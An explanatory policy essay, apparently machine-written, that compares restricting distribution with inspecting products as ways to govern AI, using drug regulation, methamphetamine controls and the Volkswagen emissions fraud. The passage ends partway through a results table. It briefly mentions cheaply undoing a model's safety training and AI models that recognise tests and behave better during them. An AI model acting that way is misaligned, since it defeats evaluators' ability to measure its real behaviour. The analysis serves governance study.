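# Controlling distribution channels versus inspecting products as ways to govern advanced AI

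## Two ways to control a dangerous product

Governments can limit the harm from a dangerous product in two broad ways. They can restrict who may sell, ship, host or receive it, or they can let it circulate, test it, and correct or withdraw what fails. Both approaches are far older than computers and now come up in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The product there is often a file of *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

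*Channel control* limits who may deal in a product, whatever the condition of the individual item. For example, a shopkeeper will refuse to sell beer to a fifteen-year-old even though nothing is wrong with the beer. *Product inspection* means testing or examining a product that is already on the market, and correcting or removing it if it fails. An official might buy toys off the shelf, find lead in the paint and make the importer take them back. *Pre-market approval* is a test that a product must pass before it may enter the channel. In most countries, the maker of a new weedkiller has to satisfy a regulator before a garden centre can stock it. Approval combines the two approaches, because officials test the product and keep it out of the channel if it fails. Many real systems add further controls, such as requiring an approved prescription drug to be dispensed by a pharmacist.

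Channel control fails through *diversion*, in which someone passes a lawfully sold product to a buyer who is not allowed to have it, as when an older brother buys beer for a minor. Sellers guard against this with *customer checks*, also known as know-your-customer checks, in which they verify a buyer's identity, location and ownership. Inspection fails when the tester misses a fault, or when a *recall*, the withdrawal of a faulty product from its users, does not reach the copies already in people's homes.

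### Rules before the harm or payment after it

Economic work on the subject grew out of a slightly different choice, between setting safety rules in advance and making people pay afterward for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (published in a law journal in 1984), named four considerations that should decide it: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each approach costs to administer.

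Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, since a factory's managers know their own process better than an official does. It also tends to have lower running costs. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that the liability system costs money only when harm occurs, whereas regulators generally have to spend more often. When cases do arise, however, estimates put the system's costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. The case for rules set in advance is stronger when those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it or may escape being sued.

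*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows how limited assets and the chance of escaping suit weaken a party's incentive to take care. A party spends x on care, an accident then happens with probability p(x), and the harm if it does is h. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h. But the party has assets y and faces a suit with probability q, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. In an invented example, a firm that has $10 million, could do $100 million of damage, and has an even chance of escaping suit takes care as if the damage were $5 million. Courts can correct for the chance of escape by multiplying damages by 1/q, as Shavell notes in the later survey, but this does not increase the incentive for a firm that already could not pay the original award.

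The regulator in this model has the opposite weakness. It can compel care even from a party with no money, but it cannot see how dangerous each party is. It therefore sets one standard for everybody, which is right for the average risk, too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Rules beat liability when q or y is low, or when the parties are much alike. Using both is generally better than using either alone, and the regulator can then set a lower standard, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the riskier parties take more care than the standard requires. If q or y is low enough, though, liability adds nothing and only the rules make parties take care.

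Channel control and inspection do not exactly match Shavell's distinction between regulation and liability. His regulation is a condition for engaging in an activity at all, so it most resembles pre-market approval. Inspection, like liability, comes after the sale and requires a maker who can be found and can afford to fix the problem, but it need not wait for an injury. The case for channel control is strongest where q and y are both close to zero. Anonymous fraudsters abroad, for example, will never pay damages, so the time to stop them is before they get the product.

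### The chance of getting caught

The usual way of thinking about enforcement comes from the economist Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). People commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending their time on something else. They weigh the gain against, roughly, the chance of conviction times the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors check 1% of firms and spot a certain fraud 80% of the time. A cheat then has a 0.8% chance of being caught, so a fraud worth $1 million pays unless the penalty exceeds $125 million.

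An inspectorate that rarely catches anyone cannot fully make up for it with harsher penalties. Police and courts cost money, while a bigger fine costs almost nothing. Becker shows that if offenders cared only about the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He does not think they do. Studies he cites, of seven felonies in American states, found that offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. Juries may also be reluctant to convict when the sentence is very harsh. Shavell's ceiling applies too, because a $125 million fine deters a company worth $10 million no more than a $10 million fine would.

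### Gatekeepers

When penalties do not reach a wrongdoer, a government can put pressure on someone whose help the wrongdoer needs. A *gatekeeper* is any private party that could prevent harm by withholding that help, such as a pharmacist, an exporter, an app store, or an AI provider. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) considered cases such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposed a test for when the law should hold gatekeepers responsible for harm they could have prevented.

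The test has four conditions, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) later applied to the online world. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, the private party must lack enough reason of its own to stop the misconduct. Third, that party must be able and willing to stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, the law must be able to get the party to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers, who have to go through the checks.

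The burden depends on the role. Kraakman distinguished between whistleblowers, who report what they notice; bouncers, who turn people away on some simple ground; and chaperones, who know a client well and keep watch over time. A shop assistant who checks a passport is a bouncer, while an AI company that reads a customer's traffic for signs of a cyberattack is much closer to a chaperone. The company's monitoring costs more and is more intrusive than a passport check.

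The condition about market alternatives is hardest to meet for digital goods. Careful sellers achieve little if buyers can easily go to a less careful one. Online copyright piracy, as Zittrain recounts it, is the extreme case. Before computer networks, large-scale copying required real investment in duplication and distribution, so there was a business to shut down. File-sharing programs let strangers pass perfect copies to one another, and the later ones had no central service to shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed such a program, but by Zittrain's account the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of such software. Zittrain expected that software developers would next be pressed to build in ways to recall or change programs that users already had.

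### Two formulas and an invented example

Let b be the share of forbidden buyers who get round the gate. Then, for channel control:

share of harm stopped = 1 − b

For inspection, let s be the share of products that inspectors examine, d the chance that they detect a fault, and r the share of faulty copies that the maker can recall. Then:

share of harm stopped = s × d × r

The harm stopped is either share multiplied by the harm the product would do with no control. Dividing the cost of the control by the harm stopped gives the cost of stopping one dollar's worth of harm. This cost should include delays and wrongful refusals for lawful customers, as well as officials' salaries.

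These formulas are crude. They treat all forbidden buyers as equally dangerous, although those who make the effort to get round a gate are probably more dangerous than average. They also leave out deterrence, even though a dishonest maker would weigh s × d, the chance of getting caught. The comparison is fair only where both controls aim at the same harm, which is not the case if one keeps beer from children and the other keeps broken glass out of beer.

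Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that laser pointers strong enough to blind someone would do $100 million of harm a year if anybody could buy one. The government could restrict them to licensed buyers. That costs $20 million a year, and a fifth of the forbidden buyers still get one (b = 0.2), so the restriction prevents $80 million of harm. Alternatively, inspectors could test the pointers on sale and order a recall of any above a safe power. They examine half the models on the market (s = 0.5), catch an over-strong one 80% of the time (d = 0.8) and get 60% of the units back (r = 0.6). That prevents $24 million of harm and costs $3 million.

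Inspection costs less per dollar of harm prevented, about 13 cents against 25 for the gate, but it leaves $76 million of harm in place, while the gate leaves $20 million. The government can also use both. If the two controls work independently, inspectors behind the gate would stop 24% of the remaining $20 million. Adding inspection would then still be worthwhile, because it would prevent another $4.8 million of harm for $3 million.

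Each forbidden buyer of a pointer has to get past the gate personally and gets only one pointer. If the product were instead a computer program that would do the same harm, one buyer who got it could copy it for all the others. If each of 20 forbidden buyers has the same one-in-five chance as before, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. With a far tighter gate, which each buyer has only a 1% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one succeeds still reaches about 99% once 500 people try.

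Whether b then rises toward 1 depends on what the successful buyer does with the program. A spy agency that steals it may well keep it to itself, in which case b stays low. Someone who posts it on a public site can move b most of the way to 1 in an afternoon. If 95% of the forbidden buyers find the posted copy, the gate still costs $20 million but now prevents only $5 million of harm.

Copying can both help and hinder inspection. All copies of a program are identical, so one examination covers them all and s can be 1. If the program runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can also repair or withdraw it for everyone at once, which makes r equal to 1, higher than the laser inspectors could hope for. Once the file is public, r falls sharply. The maker can publish a corrected version, but people who like the fault will keep the old one, and any surviving copy can be copied again. In the last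 row below, r is 0.02.

| Invented case | Share of harm stopped | Harm stopped | Cost | Cost per dollar of harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pointer, gate | 80% | $80m | $20m | $0.25 |
| Laser pointer, inspection | 24% | $24m | $3m | $0.13 |
| Program, gate, after one public leak | 5% | $5m | $20m | $4.00 |
| Program on the maker's servers, inspection | 80% | $80m | $3m | $0.04 |
| Program in public circulation, inspection | 1.6% | $1.6m | $3m | $1.88 |

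### How AI reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of ways to share a model, from keeping it fully private to releasing the weights, code and training data. Three arrangements matter most for control.

A developer may keep the weights and let only its own staff use the model. The developer and any cloud company that stores the weights can then act as gatekeepers, and a government can require a licence to export the weights, as it can for the chips that run them. Recall is easy while every copy is on machines the developer controls, because the developer can simply switch the model off. After a theft, recall is impossible, and how much further the model spreads depends on whether the thief shares the weights.

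Customers usually reach a closed model through an *API*, a connection that carries their requests to a model on the provider's computers and returns the answers. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, this lets the provider monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off an account, discontinue the model, or update its *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Resellers and cloud platforms, which often stand between the provider and the customer, can also control access. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes proposals for companies that rent out computing power to check their customers and keep records, much as banks do against money laundering. Ansari notes that these proposals are harder to apply to API traffic because they were developed around training, which involves a few large,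 identifiable customers, whereas API traffic is an enormous number of small requests, many of them from programs.

Recall works about as well as it can when a model is offered through an API, because the provider changes the model once and every customer gets the change. The provider cannot recall answers that customers have already collected, including any they use for *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one.

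*Open-weight release* means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The developer controls access only once, when it decides whether to publish. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open release cannot admit some users and exclude others, and that nobody can reverse it. A company that hosts a model can push a repair to everyone, while a repair to open weights reaches only the people who choose to install it. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights itself, contributed to the framework and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

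Some points of control remain further down the distribution chain. Sites that host model files can remove them, and app stores can refuse programs that use them. The largest models also need more computing power than most people own, so a cloud company may be able to refuse to run them. Tse and colleagues think this need for computing power means that the danger from modified frontier models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. I would not rely heavily on that, because such a group can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

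 Ordinary users then download the altered model without doing any of the difficult work.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, observe that a poor decision about access in one country creates an indefinite risk in every country. They are equally worried that tight restrictions can hold back safety research and useful applications. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes from earlier work five properties of open weights, which include both benefits and risks. Broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run a model locally are useful to a hospital whose records must stay in the building. However, the same release leaves the developer unable to withdraw access or monitor use. Any assessment of a control that keeps weights closed therefore has to include what the hospital would lose.

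When r is near zero, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) prioritizes tools for tracing harmful models and greater societal resilience to misuse, arguing that prevention alone is not reliable once weights are public. It also calls for testing against worst-case misuse. A major advantage of testing before publication is that there are no copies to recall yet, so the share of harm stopped is s × d.

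The difficulty now lies in d, because testers examine the model that the developer built, and other people will change it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retrain their own models for harmful tasks before release and measure the results. They also want developers to set a stricter limit on dangerous capability for open release than for hosted models, and they favour releasing in stages. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The developer then offered broader access and an API, and released the weights for download only after the safety evaluations were complete. It could have withdrawn the model at any point before releasing the weights.

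## Prescription-only and controlled medicines

The United States first regulated most medicines by inspection. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed federal officials to examine drugs already on the market and remove bad ones (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). Vaccine makers had faced something like a licensing requirement since 1902, but other companies could start selling a drug without prior permission.

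Two disasters changed this, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the policy research group AI Now Institute. In the 1930s a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, including children. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to prove a drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before marketing it. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, later caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it. The FDA had refused to approve it, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency more power by requiring companies to also prove that a drug worked.

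Officials could act against the elixir only after it had hurt people, while thalidomide's maker needed permission before selling the drug and did not get it. Few historical cases allow a closer comparison of inspection and approval. The comparison is lopsided, though, because deaths from a bad drug are much easier to count than deaths among people waiting for a good one.

### How a medicine reaches a patient

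A company first tests a new molecule on animals. Before testing it on people, the company must register it with the FDA as an investigational drug. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, and Phases II and III test safety and benefit in patients. The company then sends a very large file of trial results and manufacturing data to the FDA, which decides whether the company may market the drug. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision.

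Even after the drug is approved for sale, a patient can get it only if a doctor or other licensed prescriber decides they need it and a licensed pharmacist fills the prescription. Stricter rules apply to controlled substances, which are mostly drugs that people abuse. Pharmacists must make sure that a prescription for one of these has a legitimate medical purpose, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*. This part of the system is purely channel control, because the prescriber and pharmacist check the buyer and do not test the tablets.

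Controlled substances also move through a closed chain, which Congress established in 1970. Importers, manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and prescribers must all register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and any transaction outside the chain counts as diversion. The DEA limits how much of certain drugs, such as oxycodone, manufacturers may produce each year. Buyers order drugs in the two strictest classes on numbered forms that the DEA preprints with their name, location and registration number. The DEA uses one database to track these drugs from the factory to the point of sale. Another holds reports of thefts and losses, which registrants must make within one business day.

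The wholesaler's duty is vaguer. Since 1971 the rules have required manufacturers and distributors to run a system for spotting suspicious orders and to report them to the DEA. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* confirms that the law sets no quantity at which an order becomes suspicious. If a small-town pharmacy triples its oxycodone order, the wholesaler has to work out whether a cancer clinic has opened nearby or the pharmacy is supplying dealers. Wholesalers have to make such judgements constantly. Their trade body, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance (2021), says its members supply more than 180,000 pharmacies, hospitals, clinics and other sites.

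The FDA runs an inspection system alongside these controls on distribution. Its staff inspect factories. Doctors, insurers and companies send in reports of adverse events, and the agency searches electronic health records for harms that nobody has reported. It can then change a drug's label, require further trials or take the drug off the market.

According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA's power drops significantly after it approves a drug, and a figure that Carpenter and Ezell cite supports this. Companies whose new drugs were approved in 2008 committed to 85 follow-up studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments (31%). A company that skips a trial required for approval has nothing to sell, whereas it is already selling the drug when follow-up studies are due.

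The FDA's 2024 budget of $7.2 billion is a poor guide to the cost of drug control, because it also covers food, cosmetics and medical devices and leaves out what companies spend on trials. Since 1992 drug companies have funded part of the review process through fees. The AI Now Institute worries that this gives the companies leverage, because the agency has to account to them for its spending.

### Wholesalers that looked away

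Most of the opioid painkillers shipped to American towns in the 2000s would have passed any laboratory test, because they were approved drugs at the correct dose. The danger came from the number of pills and who ended up with them, which laboratory tests can't show.

Lawyers suing the opioid industry helped make federal records of opioid shipments public. *More than 100 billion pain pills saturated US over nine years*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Press Democrat, reports that shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone from 2006 to 2014 came to about 36 pills a year for every person in the country. Six licensed firms shipped 76% of the pills: McKesson, Cardinal Health, Walgreens, AmerisourceBergen, CVS and Walmart. A federal agency collected the shipment data, but the data do not separate pills for patients in pain from resold pills, so they cannot be used to measure diversion.

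The DEA made poor use of the information available to it. In its *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the agency often waited a full year for complete shipment data. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors were required to report suspicious orders, but the DEA's central database held reports from only eight of them. Most reports had gone to DEA field offices, and the DEA could not find those when the reviewers asked for them.

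Meanwhile, the agency had let the production limit for oxycodone rise to more than four times its 2002 level by 2013, and it did not cut the limit significantly until 2017. From 2013 it rarely used its strongest tool, an order that immediately suspends a firm's registration.

Kraakman's test requires gatekeepers to be willing as well as able to stop misconduct. Wholesalers earn money only on the orders they ship, so their willingness had to come mainly from fear of the DEA, and they had little to fear. The Press Herald reports civil and administrative cases against more than a dozen distributors over a decade from 2006, which is very roughly one case a year for every thousand firms with a duty to report. Prosecutors did not file criminal charges against wholesalers until 2019.

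Tougher penalties came late. In *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), DEA concluded that it could no longer trust a wholesaler with its registrations, having accused the firm of failing to report thousands of unusually large opioid orders. In 2022, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay state and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years, or about $1.2 billion a year combined. The Inspector General's review puts the economic burden of the opioid epidemic at $78.5 billion a year. The wholesalers did not cause all of that burden, but even a record settlement recovered very little of what refusing the orders might have saved.

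Other gatekeepers also failed. DEA officials told the Inspector General that OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, was diverted from legitimate use through theft, forged prescriptions, overprescribing and "doctor shopping", in which a patient tries one doctor after another until one prescribes it. A pharmacist who receives a genuine prescription from a careless or corrupt doctor has little evidence that anything is wrong.

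### Buyers who went elsewhere

Even if wholesalers had been more honest, they would not have stopped people who had already turned to illegal suppliers. According to the Inspector General's review, nearly 80% of people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid. This figure does not show how many of them switched because legal pills became harder to get. Methamphetamine allows a clearer test because governments restricted its ingredients on known dates.

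Illegal methamphetamine producers came to depend on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, decongestants found in ordinary cold medicines. Making either one requires a large industrial plant, so there are few factories to watch. In 1995 the federal government disrupted the supply to illegal producers, and Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the results in *The War on Drugs*. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but there was no substantial drop in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

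The next attempt restricted retail sales. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these cold medicines a customer could buy and required shops to keep them out of customers' reach. Most also required buyers to show identification. A federal law then extended similar limits to the whole country.

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) uses the laws' staggered dates to estimate their effect. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in states without a new law from the change in states with one. If the number of labs fell by 50 in states without a new law and by 70 in states with one, the law's estimated effect would be a reduction of 20 labs. The estimates also allow for each state's own trend.

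They estimated that the laws cut the number of labs by 36%. Domestic production fell less, by about 25%, because the labs that closed were mostly small. They found no rise in price after adjusting for purity, and no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals or in drug arrests. These are indirect measures of use, and the workplace data end in April 2006, too early to follow the states that acted last, but the results are consistent with each other. Users apparently got the drug from outside their own state, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

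The laws did more to reduce the dangers of the labs, which catch fire, explode and contaminate houses. *Drug Control* (2013), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, states that the DEA had spent more than $142 million cleaning up labs since 2002, and that police had reported more than 21,000 children affected by them over ten years. Closing a third of the labs reduces these harms even if nobody stops taking the drug. In the gate formula, b was low enough to matter for lab fires and close to 1 for drug use.

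Producers soon found ways around the limits. GAO's count of lab incidents fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. GAO attributed the rebound partly to a new technique for making very small batches and partly to "smurfing", in which members of a group each buy the legal maximum at several shops and pool their purchases. By the end of 2012, 19 states had systems that could block sales to customers who had reached the limit. These systems did not reduce lab incidents, because a smurfing group can get what it needs without any member exceeding the limit.

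Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and lab incidents declined. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared results under a prescription-only law with an estimate of what would have happened without it, based on places that had no such law. They concluded that these laws can reduce the number of small labs, but they found no effect on methamphetamine prices and thought production might move out of state. The laws also burdened people with colds, though GAO lacked the data to measure how much. It found no substantial increase in workload for doctors and pharmacists.

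Mexico tightened its own controls from mid-2007. According to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market*, producers there switched to ingredients that were easier to get and harder to control, and American labs could not compete. The DEA recorded only 890 domestic incidents in 2019. NewsNation, citing a DEA assessment, reports that nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States now comes from Mexico.

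Users ended up with cheap, very pure methamphetamine. The DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* put average purity above 90% and found that the price of a pure gram fell by 17.6% between the start of 2013 and the end of 2017. The share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year rose by 195% from 2010 to 2018, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. The limits on cold medicine did not prevent these changes, but they may have had little to do with them, because the Mexican groups were improving their methods anyway.

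Unlicensed online pharmacies sell ordinary prescription drugs outside the licensed supply chain. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, whose members license American pharmacies, reviewed more than 11,000 websites during the 2010s and found that about 95% broke US law or the association's own standards. The count shows how easily a seller can start trading without a licence, but it is a poor measure of how many pills these sites sell, since one operator can run hundreds of them.

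The wholesalers had known addresses, and they had assets and registrations to lose, so faster suspensions and better use of the data could have stopped much of what they shipped. Those remedies don't work against a foreign trafficker or an anonymous website. Controlling distribution mostly delays the supply from such sources, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly somebody else can take over the trade.

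### An "FDA for AI"

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested vetting future AI models that might create security vulnerabilities, so that developers would release them only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked the plan to worries about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Others had been proposing an FDA for AI for years, often without saying much about what it would do.

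Carpenter and Ezell explain more precisely how pre-market approval works. The regulator's power to refuse approval makes companies test more than they otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because much of their profit comes from new products that will need approval later. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for drugs and find that many of them are missing for AI.

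AI also lacks a clear definition of the product to be approved. A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients. People who deploy an AI model can retrain it or connect it to other software, and nobody has settled how much change makes it a new product that needs its own approval. It is also unclear at what stage approval should be required. A failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers hardly anyone, but a thief can copy the weights of a model that its developer never released. Regulators worried about theft might have to license large training runs or data centres as well as releases.

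Even with a settled definition, testers would not know everything they should test for. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage and estimate its probability. With AI, people can name some harms but cannot estimate their probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell judge the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk to be perhaps the greatest obstacle.

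Risks from AI can also spread far beyond the people who choose to use it. A strict regulator gains less if developers can move to a laxer country and the harm comes back across the border, much as methamphetamine did. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. They don't consider the problem hopeless, since European drug regulators were once laxer than the FDA and moved towards its standards. Also, training the largest models takes so much computing power that its suppliers may be able to notice an unreported project. They think the conditions for approval may not exist yet, but that regulators could build them through experience, as they did with drugs over most of a century. They concede that this is a poor plan if the worst harm comes early.

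The AI Now Institute thinks the shortage of evidence is a reason to consider approval. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. An AI company that needed evidence of safety and benefit to sell its product would have to develop ways to measure both. The institute says companies now mostly define their own tests and look for dangers without showing that the product works. The FDA also publishes much of what it receives, which helps doctors and insurers reject drugs they consider ineffective.

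The neglected follow-up studies on approved drugs support this argument. A government can demand test results without holding a veto, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did, but it should then expect weaker compliance. The institute does not endorse a new agency, however. It thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications better than general-purpose models, the subject of Hassett's proposal, because nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses in advance.

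Opponents argue that waiting for approval would do more harm than the models. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, opens with beta blockers. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It plausibly attributes the delays to the fact that people blame officials for approving a harmful drug but seldom for delaying a useful one.

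The essay compares the 10–15 years that a typical drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10–15 months that an AI model often lasts. This overstates the likely delay from reviewing a model, because the drug figure includes discovery and all the trials. The White House considered a 90-day review in its draft order and settled on 30 days. Thirty days is 7–10% of a product life of 10–15 months, and 90 days is 20–30%. The longer review would be a serious burden, but the shorter one is easier to defend if reviewers can learn something useful in a month.

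The complaint about large firms is harder to answer, because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff and can survive a late launch, which start-ups, university labs and open-source developers often cannot. The AI Now Institute itself calls the FDA a clear example of regulation that hinders competition. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may even depend partly on an industry having few firms, since a regulator can watch only a limited number. Exempting all but the most capable models would spare most small developers, but not a small group that wanted to modify and publish one of the most capable open models. The essay's other legal objection is that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech resembles an unconstitutional prior restraint.

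The technology industry and people within the White House resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Trump postponed the signing on the day of the ceremony (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he signed in June leaves review before release voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

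Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for using that benchmark in a compulsory review. Whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, much more so than whether it could help somebody build a bioweapon. Carpenter and Ezell's worry about measurement therefore has less force for harms from software exploits. A voluntary review also does nothing about a reckless developer, or about one that cooperates today and changes its mind later.

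A high score on the benchmark would not settle whether to allow a release, because the skill that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network also helps the hospital find the weakness first. Regulators face a similar problem with oxycodone, which they handle by approving the drug and restricting who can get it. Even the essay against an FDA for AI accepts that it may be reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models, which is a form of channel control. An AI company applying such a rule would have to check its customers and, like the opioid wholesalers, would lose revenue from each one it refused. It could apply the rule only while it kept the model's weights private.

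## Car emissions tests and the Volkswagen fraud

In the United States, new cars need approval before they can be sold, much as new drugs do. A carmaker must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model and apply again each model year. California has its own standards and issues its own approvals through the California Air Resources Board. Regulators can also test cars that people already own and have the maker recall those that pollute too much. These inspections catch many ordinary faults, and emissions recalls affect about three million vehicles a year, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2015).

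Volkswagen got its diesel cars through approval and inspections for about six years because both relied on the same laboratory test, which the cars could detect.

### A test that carmakers knew in advance

For the test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American pattern lasts 31 minutes and imitates 11 miles of city driving with frequent stops. Regulators publish the pattern so that anyone can repeat the test and get a comparable result. Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that publishing it also lets a manufacturer program a car to behave differently during the test.

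Some variation is legal, and Scientific American gives the example of software that adjusts emissions when an engine needs extra power to climb a steep hill. The maker has to declare any such feature to the EPA and justify it. A feature that weakens the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason is a *defeat device*, and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. But the agency depended heavily on the maker's honesty, because it could not tell from a tailpipe measurement what was in the software.

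Volkswagen described what it did in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides was about to take effect. These gases contribute to smog and are linked to asthma attacks. The engineers' supervisors realised the company could not meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. They had software written that recognised the driving patterns used in official tests and ran the emission controls fully only during a test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

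Christopher Grundler, an EPA official, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the software detected tests using the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. The steering wheel's position is an obvious clue because a car on rollers can run the equivalent of 11 miles without turning.

The cheating made the cars cheaper to run and easier to sell. Some of them had a trap that stores nitrogen oxides and fills up within five minutes. To clear it, the engine must burn a richer fuel mixture for a few seconds, which wastes fuel and produces more soot. The soot wears out a separate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that this filter lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but Volkswagen needed it to last 120,000.

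IAV, a German engineering company, admitted in an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that its staff had helped design the cheating software, which went into about 335,000 cars. One of its managers knew the software's purpose by 2008 and told employees to carry on. IAV could have acted as a gatekeeper by refusing to help, but it had little reason to because Volkswagen was its customer.

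Regulators did check Volkswagen's results. ICCT (2015) reports that the American authorities retested about 15% of vehicles and that manufacturers ran about 2,000 tests on cars in use. But those later tests also took place on rollers. The United States required on-road emissions checks for heavy trucks but not for cars. In the inspection formula, s could be high, but d was close to zero for this fraud, and more tests of the same kind would not have raised d. AI models that recognise tests and behave differently during them pose a similar problem.

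### Three cars on the road

The study that exposed the fraud began with the assumption that diesel cars sold in the United States were clean. Researchers at the European Commission had found that European diesel cars emitted four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to use cars built to the stricter American limits to show European legislators that carmakers could do better. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, recall that their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of $193,662 and received $69,387.

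*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the team's tests of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. Two came from rental agencies and one from a private owner, so Volkswagen had no chance to prepare them. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in each car and drove it on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 km. California's regulator tested the two Volkswagens on rollers for comparison.

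| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
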